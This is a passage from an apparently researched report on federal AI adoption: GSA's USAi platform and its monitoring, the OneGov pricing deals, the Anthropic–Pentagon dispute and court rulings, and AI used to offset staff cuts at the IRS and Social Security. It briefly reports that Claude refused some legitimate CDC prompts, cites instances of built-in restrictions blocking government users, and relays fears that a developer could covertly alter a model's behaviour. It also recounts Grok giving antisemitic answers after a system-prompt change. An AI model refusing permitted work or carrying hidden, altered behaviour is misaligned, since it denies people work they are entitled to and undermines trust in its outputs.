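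The president's decision therefore cut off agencies on the platform from a set of models, whatever their own staff thought of them. The agencies would have had to stop using the models even without USAi, since the directive applied to everyone, but the shared platform let GSA carry out much of the order centrally, without waiting for each agency to act. A judge reversed the decision, and there is no public sign that any GSA official tried to reverse it. Still, this was a dispute over a supplier, and it is not evidence that anyone changed the models' answers to federal employees.

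That would require changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. According to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025), xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler responses that year after someone apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims. GSA could similarly tell its chatbot to treat the president's reading of a disputed law as settled. Memos drafted with it might then change across several agencies on the same day, and staff might not know why.

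In its published instructions, GSA tells the model to prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity, never to knowingly deceive users, and not to prefer or recommend any political view. This is very different from the "TrumpGPT" that Rozenshtein imagined, which would check each memo against the president's wishes. GSA also tells the model that it is not an expert in law, contracts or government policy, and should refer users to appropriate material. An official who asks whether an order is legal should therefore get only general guidance, which makes the chatbot a poor substitute for a government lawyer. But GSA publishes only some of its instructions, so outsiders cannot rule out unpublished ones that conflict with these.

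GSA's instructions also apply only to the chatbot. An agency that uses the API writes its own instructions, and GSA adds no safeguards to the Google, Anthropic and Meta models beyond the companies' own. This protects an agency from interference by GSA, but not career officials from their own agency's leaders, who could have someone write a prompt as slanted as the one Justin Fox used on the humanities grants.

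The usage records raise a similar problem. Before USAi opened, Senator Schatz's office wrote a letter about AI.gov, a platform GSA was then planning, and warned that removing barriers to data-sharing could weaken protections at agencies with different legal duties. GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said GSA had deliberately blocked its own access to other agencies' usage data. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, administrators at each agency can read their own staff's prompts and the model's answers for a limited time before the system deletes them.

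Career officials who object to an order have more to fear from their own agency seeing these records than from GSA seeing them. If an official asks the chatbot whether a supervisor's instruction breaks the law, or uses it to draft a whistleblower complaint, the agency would have a record. GSA's *USAi System Rules of Behavior* warns users to expect monitoring of everything they enter and receive. In a June 2026 privacy assessment of its own copy of USAi, GSA (2026) states that it can produce reports on individuals' usage but that the system "is not deployed as an employee surveillance tool". GSA deletes raw prompts after 30 days and keeps redacted ones longer. No public evidence shows that any agency has searched USAi's records for dissent.

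Whitman (2025), in *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, describes the chatbot as the first of three tiers in GSA's plans for AI. In the third, GSA would embed AI "directly into mission systems and high-impact applications", where it could influence decisions about people's rights or money. For consequential uses of the API, GSA advises agencies to require review by people with enough "context and authority to correct or reject the result". Such a reviewer could still refuse to approve a bad decision, but GSA lets each agency decide which outputs need one.

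## Agreements with AI companies and the dispute over permitted uses

Private companies own the models behind USAi and the government's other chatbots, and they set their own rules on how customers may use them. So a government that relies on these models needs some cooperation from people it doesn't employ. In August 2025, three of the companies agreed to supply their models to federal agencies for almost nothing. Six months later, one of them, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which led to Trump's order against the company.

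### The one-dollar agreements

GSA negotiated the deals through OneGov, its program of government-wide purchasing agreements made directly with technology companies.

| Company | Product | Price | Who could buy | Original length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | Executive branch | One year |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | All three branches | Up to one year |
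| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Federal agencies | Through 2026 |

In *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025), OpenAI also promised training and 60 days of unlimited access to advanced features. Fox Business reported Google's terms in *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*.

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic charged $1 per agency or $1 per user. GSA's announcement offered "Access for $1 Per Agency". *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended the deal to the end of October 2026 and describes the price as $1 per user. Either the terms changed with the extension or the article is mistaken. The difference hardly matters, because even at $1 per user, an agency with 50,000 employees would have paid only $50,000.

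GSA wanted the low prices partly so that agencies could try the technology. According to GSA, Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing service, said in September 2026 that agencies had wanted to test it "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Josh Gruenbaum, who held the post in 2025, told Fox Business that GSA was using "the federal wallet" as leverage in its negotiations.

The companies presented the offers as a public service, but they also had a commercial reason to make them. An employee who has spent a year drafting documents with ChatGPT will probably want to keep it, and the federal government is a very large customer. Gruenbaum expected agencies to start with help desks and call centers and later move to "very agentic" systems, which do more of the work on their own. Those systems would bring the companies far more revenue once the introductory prices ended.

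By September 2026, GSA said its AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. The employee count probably includes military personnel, since it is far larger than the civilian workforce. GSA did not explain how it calculated the savings. If it compared the promotional prices with normal ones, the savings figure is also a rough guide to how much the same access could cost later, although many agencies would never have bought it at full price.

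An agency that reorganizes its work around a nearly free tool may later have to choose between paying much more for it and doing the work by hand with fewer people. Dependence could also give a supplier influence over policy, if an agency could not do without a model whose maker objected to one of its uses. Pentagon officials came to fear that Anthropic would have this kind of influence.

### Anthropic's two limits

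*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute, drawing on both sides' emails and sworn statements. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

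Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person controlling them.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Such a term, usually called "any lawful use", lets the government use an AI system for any legal purpose, even one the company's own rules prohibit. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for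 AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes things possible in surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei was therefore objecting to uses that might be legal. A career official who raised the same objection would have had little protection under whistleblower law.

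The Pentagon considered the restrictions unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. It also objected to a private company having the final word. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to the radio station WFMD.

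Officials also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Lin found that Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and that he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Still, a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call to a company during an operation.

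### The order to stop using Claude

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He said he would otherwise label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

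At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

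The law behind Hegseth's label defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had mainly used such labels against companies from rival countries. Baker Botts, a law firm, says this was the first time the government had labeled an American company under that law.

Agencies complied quickly with the ban. OPM blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, the VA and Homeland Security cut off access within about a week. In the internal messages that Lin quotes, staff pass on the order or work out how to follow it, and nobody questions whether it is legal. An official who refused to carry it out might have had a good legal argument, because Lin later ruled that most of the agencies Anthropic sued had acted unlawfully in ending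 their relationship with the company.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Canadian Lawyer reported that xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Michael kept negotiating, however. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the label, Michael reviewed Amodei's latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

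### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the California case, Lin suspended Trump's directive and the other measures challenged there on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's label under the second law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict. Civilian agencies could therefore use Claude again that spring, while the Pentagon could continue to exclude it.

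The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| Question | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the Pentagon use? | A Pentagon procurement law that Congress wrote in 2010 | A 2018 supply chain security law |
| Why did it act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was there a real security risk? | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding one |
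| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |
| Was the label lawful? | No | Yes |

Lin concluded that officials acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he labeled it a danger. The government's written justification was a four-page memo that Michael signed three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. It cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk.

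The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's explanation that it had acted over the contract. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also held that weighing such risks is a job for the president and the defense secretary. The court cited several occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

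The two courts were partly assessing different dangers. Anthropic gave Lin unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. By the summer the government was emphasizing the risk that Anthropic could secretly build its moral views into a future model before delivering it. Any developer could do that, and Lin noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models in this respect. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. The remaining question was whether officials could distrust Anthropic in particular, and the courts disagreed about how much evidence that required.

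Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, wrote that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her distinction would also separate an official who openly refuses an order from one who quietly sabotages it. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

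Other parts of the government meanwhile wanted to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, to find and fix security flaws. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it in the spring. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) called this "an awkward needle to thread" for an administration defending the label in court. An agency might trust a model to look for software bugs but not to support combat, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory, but together they make it harder to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

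Neither ruling has ended the dispute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal Lin's decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, warning that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

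### Whether a company can refuse as an official could

When David Lebryk refused a single request to pause aid payments at the Treasury, he decided only for himself, whereas Anthropic's leaders decided for every military user at once. The government could not get around them by finding a more willing employee at the company, as it had found more willing officials at the Treasury and the Justice Department. This gives a few executives much more power than any career official has. Hegseth accused Anthropic's leaders of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

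In practice, Anthropic could not veto particular military uses of Claude because it could not see them. Lin found that the two prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not read the Pentagon's prompts. If a military unit had used Claude to monitor Americans, the company would probably not have known. A company in this position has to refuse broad categories of use in advance and then trust its customer to comply. Danielle Sassoon, by contrast, knew the evidence when she refused to drop the Adams case.

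The model does receive each request, so refusals trained into it are closer to an official's refusal. They can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An official who knew the agency's work would have understood why it needed the answers.

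A rival can also replace a company very quickly. OpenAI had an agreement within hours, whereas the Treasury needed about a week to get around Lebryk. One company's refusal can keep a capability from the government only if every other capable supplier also refuses, and at least two accepted. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI is a competitor. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so there were potential objectors inside the rival firms too.

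Signing a new contract is faster than replacing the software. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, and trade associations told Lin that the measures had frozen partnerships and thrown contractors' work "into disarray". Dependence on Claude made the break disruptive but did not prevent it, and one company serving the Food and Drug Administration switched to another model.

Anthropic could defend itself afterwards much better than an official could. It won a court order 17 days after suing, while a dismissed employee may wait months for the Merit Systems Protection Board. Lin's ruling also gave its speech stronger protection than an employee's. Courts let the government restrict its employees' speech more than the public's, and sometimes apply the same standard to contractors. Lin did not apply this looser standard to Anthropic because the government had used its sovereign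 power to punish the company instead of simply ending a contract.

But even Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The law might protect a company from punishment for refusing, but it does not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same uses elsewhere. It is also unclear whether Anthropic prevented anything, since the Pentagon maintained that existing law and policy already dealt with both uses. Anthropic's refusal had more effect as a public warning, because it forced officials to explain themselves in court and put their emails on the record, much as the prosecutors' letters did in the Adams case.

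### GSA's clause on lawful use

On March 6, 2026, a week after Trump's order, GSA published a draft contract clause that would have extended the Pentagon's demand to civilian purchases. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a seller to give the government an irrevocable license to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's discretionary policies. If the seller's terms conflicted with the clause, the clause would prevail.

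The draft would also have covered AI developers that had no contract with GSA. A business that sold the VA a document tool built on another company's model would have been responsible for the other company's compliance. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the license and the ban on refusals as a clear response to the Anthropic dispute. According to Baker Botts, sellers on GSA's main purchasing schedule would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place. The firm warned that the leading AI companies might leave instead, since federal sales were a small part of their business.

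Agencies have good reasons to want such a clause. They need to know that a tool they have paid for will work, and without the clause, two agencies could have different powers under the same law because their suppliers have different usage rules. The draft also required sellers to give people a way to oversee the system and trace how it reached an answer.

However, GSA did not specify who would decide whether a purpose was lawful. In practice, the agency's own lawyers would usually decide, and they have to follow the president's reading of the law. A company's rules matter most where the law is unclear or out of date, as Amodei argued about surveillance. Under the March draft, the company could no longer have relied on its rules in those cases.

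GSA wrote that the draft's ban on refusals did not require companies to retrain their models. Companies would have had to remove separate filters and standing instructions that blocked lawful requests, but they could apparently have kept refusals that a model had learned in training. Baker Botts also saw a conflict between the ban and the clause's requirement for truthful answers. Developers sometimes make a model refuse questions it can't answer reliably, so removing those refusals could produce more false answers.

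After strong objections from industry, GSA published a much narrower version in June. The government's license would cover only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). For example, an agency that bought a chatbot to answer benefits questions could not use it to investigate the people asking unless the contract covered that work. The new version would apply only to language models that process government data, and would exempt those built into common products such as word processors. It is less clear whether the ban on refusals survived.

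GSA accepted comments on the revision until August 3, 2026, and its status since then is uncertain. The OpenAI agreement that GSA announced in September includes "GSA's AI terms and conditions", but GSA did not say in the announcement whether these contain the new clause. The retreat in June did not change Hegseth's January instruction, which covers the military's own contracts.

### Paying for use

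The September agreement gives agencies 50% off OpenAI's usage prices from October 1, 2026, through the end of 2028. Agencies pay for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and don't have to spend a minimum amount. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms.

Anthropic signed a similar agreement on October 27, eight months to the day after Trump promised that the government would not do business with it again. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a 40% discount on its products for government, also with no minimum. The company was still fighting the Pentagon in court, but Wilkinson found that its relations with officials elsewhere in the government seemed solid. Google had not announced a new deal by then, and its $0.47 offer was due to expire on November 15, earlier than the original reports suggested.

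Anthropic reported that federal civilian agencies' use of Claude had grown about 20-fold in a year, although it didn't give the underlying numbers and use may have started from a low base. Trump's order evidently didn't keep civilian agencies away from Claude for long. The growth also suggests that the promotional prices worked as the companies probably hoped. Anthropic estimates that its discount will save the government $1 billion. If that saving is 40% of the normal price, the government would still pay about $1.5 billion for a service that had cost each agency $1.

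Agencies that pay by use don't have to buy licenses for staff who never open the chatbot, and they can leave without a penalty. But Wilkinson cites two research firms on the drawbacks: Gartner warns that these costs are hard to predict, and an analyst at Forrester found that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. An agency that uses a model to process applications automatically will pay for each one. If it no longer has the staff who used to read them, it may be unable to stop using the model, even when the price rises or the agency loses confidence in it.

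## AI as a remedy for lost staff, August 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025 the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, said the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for the employees it had lost. He called AI "the number one thing" that would help with staff shortages, according to Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025). More than 148,000 people had left the government by then. Agencies had already cut staff and were now looking for software to help with the consequences, so his remark is weak evidence that AI caused anyone to lose a job.

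Barbaccia also saw a limited role for AI, collecting the information "that a human needs to make a decision" and delivering it quickly. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University researcher who had worked in the Biden administration, objected that firing experts and then trying to replace their years of knowledge with AI doesn't work.

Auditors have since examined how two large agencies coped, the IRS and the Social Security Administration. Frank Bisignano has run both since fall 2025.

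### The IRS's 2026 filing season

The IRS lost 31,273 employees, about 30% of its staff, between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the agency. The departures included 7,512 contact representatives, who answer taxpayers' calls, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. The IRS was counting on several tools, only some of which use AI, to operate with fewer people.

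| Tool | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agentforce | Summarizing and searching case files | No public measurement found |
| Voicebots | Answering routine questions by phone | Completed 17% of the calls they took |
| Zero Paper Initiative | Turning paper returns into digital files | 750,000 more individual returns digitized than in the 2025 season |
| Taxpayer 360 | Showing phone staff all of a taxpayer's records in one place | Not ready for wide use in the 2026 season |

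Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reported that the IRS was introducing Agentforce, made by the software company Salesforce, in three offices, including the Office of Chief Counsel. This was the IRS's first use of AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own. Andrew De Mello was leading the Office of Chief Counsel when he refused to hand over taxpayers' addresses in June 2025. A Salesforce executive said the agents could not make final decisions or pay out money, so under those limits they could not have taken over De Mello's decision. Rob Fitzpatrick, a lawyer in the office who had at first resisted using AI, said it would now be "negligence" not to use it. He thought the IRS layoffs probably had causes other than AI.

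The tools for handling paper and phone calls were running late. TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service’s Readiness for the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) warned in January that they might not bring the expected benefits that season. By early December, contractors had scanned only 4% of 10.7 million paper individual returns. Employees testing Taxpayer 360 were reporting bugs, and the IRS planned to give it to 5,000 phone staff by September, five months after most people file. TIGTA attributed that delay to the government shutdown and shifting priorities. The technology division that works on these tools had also lost about 16% of its staff by October 2025, so the cuts probably made it harder to build the software meant to offset them.

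The filing season still went better than many people had feared. The IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns, about 98% of them filed electronically. Erin Collins, who leads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organization inside the IRS that helps taxpayers, credited the agency's technology as a main reason (*National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress*, 2026). Much of this technology is probably ordinary processing software, which the IRS has been improving for years, rather than language models.

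People who needed help from an employee fared worse. Staff answered 9.9 million calls, down from 12.4 million in the 2025 season, and the average time on hold rose from eight minutes to 14. Brookings estimated that the longer waits took up about a million extra hours of taxpayers' time. The IRS received only 4% fewer calls, perhaps partly because online services had improved, but its employees answered 20% fewer. They answered 19% of calls to the line for people whose returns the IRS had stopped over suspected identity theft. They answered 31% of calls to the line for people who couldn't pay their full tax bill, after an average wait of 45 minutes.

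The voicebots did little to close this gap. Most callers who reached one asked for an employee or hung up, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2026 Filing Season*. In IRS surveys, 80% of taxpayers found the agency's text chatbots unhelpful, Dille reported.

The staff cuts caused only part of the decline in phone service. The IRS had also lowered its target for answering calls on its main lines from 85% to 70%, partly on Collins's advice. In earlier years, its staff had spent more than a million hours a year waiting for calls while paperwork piled up. The IRS slightly beat the lower target, and Collins found that the change helped many people whose letters might otherwise have gone unanswered for months. The target did not cover the lines with the worst results.

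Bisignano told senators in April that the IRS could have "less people and better results" (Heckman, 2026, *Less people and better results*). That was a fair description for a taxpayer with a simple electronic return, but not for someone on the identity theft line. Collins warned that a "digital-first" agency must not become a "digital-only" one.

The IRS also needed people to get through the season. It hired 2,287 employees for taxpayer services between September 2025 and early January, although 590 of them already worked at the agency. It invited 1,262 people who had accepted deferred resignation to come back, and 422 did. In February it ordered 1,173 employees from other divisions to work in taxpayer services for 120 days, and later extended the assignment for most of them. More than half came from the top three grades of the general pay scale, where many senior specialists work. Such assignments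 take experienced officials away from their usual work, including any decisions they might have questioned, without dismissing them. There is no sign that the IRS used the assignments to remove objectors.

### Social Security's telephone bot

The best evidence of software taking over employees' work comes from the Social Security Administration. The agency had about 57,000 employees before the cuts and about 51,400 in late 2025, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. In April 2025 it introduced an AI phone bot on its national helpline. The bot answers 74 common questions, and the wider automated system can also report the status of a claim or order a replacement Medicare card. The agency had moved the helpline to the platform behind the bot in August 2024, before Trump returned to office.

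Automation handled about 2.9 million calls a month at the Social Security Administration in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 300,000 the year before, according to the inspector general's audit *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). The increase may be smaller than it looks, because until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, and one call can include several responses. In September, after the agency corrected its method, automation handled 1.6 million calls, still more than five times the previous fiscal year's monthly average.

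The audit's figures also suggest that employees spoke to fewer callers, about 33 million in the 2025 fiscal year compared with roughly 38 million a year earlier, although the auditors did not check the older data. The total number of callers served rose by 65%, and automation accounts for all the growth.

However, a call that automation "handled" may not have solved the caller's problem. The agency surveys people who speak to an employee, but not those who speak only to the bot. In a small, unscientific test of about 25 calls to the helpline, AARP found that the bot sometimes could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, described a client who asked about an appeal and heard about a railroad retirement program instead. Dama also said the bot had improved dramatically since its introduction.

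Waiting times fell, but by how much depends on the measure.

| Measure | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Average speed of answer" | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Wait for callers who stayed on hold | 51 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Wait for a callback | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

The agency publicizes the first measure, which counts anyone who immediately accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. This lowers the average. Bisignano has used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about the waits, and the agency replied, correctly, that the auditors had found its published figures accurate. All three measures also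 improved over the year, but a caller told that the average was seven minutes would have been badly misled about how long it would take to reach a person.

The bot probably contributed to the improvement in spring. The average speed of answer fell from 30 minutes in January to 13 in June, even though the number of employees available for the helpline fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000. A surge of calls about a new benefits law also eased after March, so the bot was not the only cause. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phones, which cut the average from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. Those employees could not serve visitors at their own offices on those days. The agency said it had found no major problems in the field offices, but the auditors did not examine those offices.

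Bisignano told Congress that the average had fallen below five minutes in May 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*. By then Social Security was hiring again. NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again* reported that the agency had lost 1,727 customer service representatives since the start of 2025, had hired more than 500 people for its call centers and aimed to hire more than 1,000 employees in all. While it waited for the new employees, the agency asked staff who check the quality of its work to volunteer to answer calls for 120 days.

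An employee who tells people the status of a claim would also rarely need to refuse an improper order. The bot replaced labor but did little to remove people who could have acted as a check on the agency's leaders.

### Hiring people again

Agencies across the government found they needed some of the positions they had paid people to leave. The Partnership for Public Service matched 20,557 people who had accepted deferred resignation with someone hired into the same kind of job, in the same part of the same agency, by June 2026. Agencies hired 8,642 of these replacements between February and August 2025, before the people they matched had left the payroll, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds*. The Agriculture Department, for example, advertised for consumer safety inspectors in 54 cities where an inspector later left through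 deferred resignation.

OPM disputed the findings and pointed out that agencies had not replaced about 85% of the people who took the offer (Newhouse, 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). The findings and OPM's figure can both be right. The unfilled jobs don't show that AI is doing the work, because agencies may have dropped it, spread it among the remaining staff or let a backlog grow. The rehiring doesn't prove that AI failed either, since many agencies may never have tried it for those jobs.

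The replacements started 1.4 grades lower on average, and about 63% had never worked for the federal government. Most of these newcomers will start on probation, without the job protection their predecessors had. An agency can therefore fill a vacancy with someone who is less likely to notice an improper order and more likely to lose their job for objecting to it.

Some of the reversals were at agencies where AI had already been used in 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities, where DOGE had used ChatGPT to justify canceling grants, lost two-thirds of its staff and was hiring again by March 2026. It laid off Molly Hardy, its 2024 employee of the year, and later invited her to interview for a job, but she declined. GSA, which had given its whole staff a chatbot, planned to hire about 400 people after losing nearly 40% of its workforce, according to *GSA rebuilding staff after DOGE-driven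 workforce cuts* (Chaedrol, 2026), which summarizes a Federal News Network report.

Other agencies had cut too fast. The health department laid off 10,000 people and later set out to hire 12,000. In December 2026, GAO described how the Education Department's research institute had rushed to shrink and then had to reverse many of its decisions, at a cost of millions of dollars (Newhouse, 2026, *Rehired researchers, restored contracts*).

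Kupor told NOTUS that he was no longer hearing of a goal to cut the number of federal employees and described the current work as "reshaping" the workforce. But most agencies had replaced only a small share of the people they lost, according to Don Kettl, a scholar of public administration. The office that runs the Agriculture Department's nutrition programs had replaced 0.3% of its losses.

### What two saved hours a week amount to

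Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in their latest inventories, more than double the previous year's total, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). Barbaccia, who left the government in August 2026, expected the number to double again, according to FedScoop's *Federal CIO Greg Barbaccia on AI-ready federal talent*. Brookings found that a few large agencies account for most of the use. At the IRS, though, 77 of the 126 uses listed in June 2025 were still in development, and GAO found that the list was incomplete.

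A State Department estimate comes closer to measuring the work that AI saves. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Gray Barrett, an official who helps the department's staff use AI, said its chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average.

If 1,000 users each save two hours a week, they save 2,000 hours in total. At 40 hours a week, that equals the work of 50 full-time employees, or 5% of the users' combined working time. This is a substantial saving for a tool that costs far less than 50 salaries.

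The cuts were larger than that. The big agencies shrank by 11.3% between December 2024 and January 2026, so an average group of 1,000 employees became 887. If each of the 887 saved two hours a week, together they would gain the equivalent of about 44 full-time employees, well under half of the 113 who had left. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone saves as much time with a chatbot as Barrett estimated, and GSA's early usage records make that doubtful. Barrett also did not explain how he arrived at two hours, or whether he subtracted the time people spend checking the answers.

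Saved hours also can't fill a particular vacancy. Two hours a week is 24 minutes a day for each of 1,000 people with different jobs. If the only lawyer who understands a grant program leaves, the time colleagues save on email won't replace that lawyer's knowledge or authority to sign off on a decision.

Saving existing staff as many hours as 50 officials would work does not add 50 people who might object to an order. It could give them more time to read what they are approving, if managers let them keep that time instead of giving them more cases.

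### The loss of technology staff

Agencies need people who can test AI systems, monitor them and recognize when they fail. Many of those people left in 2025. OPM recorded 17,074 departures from technology and telecommunications jobs, according to MeriTalk. Of these workers, 8,910 left through deferred resignation and only 435 through layoffs. The rest retired, resigned or left in other ways. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) puts the total at nearly 20,000, probably because it also counts data specialists.

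Because there were few layoffs, agencies mostly did not choose which technologists they lost. Anyone with skills that private companies wanted could take months of paid leave and look for a better-paid job. Layoffs might not have kept these skills much better. Menchaca (2026), in *Public comment*, notes that layoffs tend to fall on newer employees, who often have the most marketable skills.

The damage was clearest at the IRS. One research group there lost 63 people who had been working on AI full-time or part-time. GAO concluded in March 2026 that the agency did not have enough skilled employees to support its AI tools or develop new ones, and had no plan for finding more. In the IRS's technology division, 29% of the staff left. The agency then moved another 1,143 people out of the division, bringing the total reduction to 42%.

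The administration has been trying to recruit replacements. Its Tech Force program offers two-year jobs to early-career technologists, but by mid-2026 it had hired only 125 of a planned 1,000. In November a Treasury unit was recruiting technology staff again while also promoting AI, according to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026). Kupor argues that software development skills were rare among government technology workers even before the cuts, so some of the new hires may know more about AI than the people they replace. But the new hires will know less about the agencies' systems, and many will leave after two years.

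### Whether a person still checks the output

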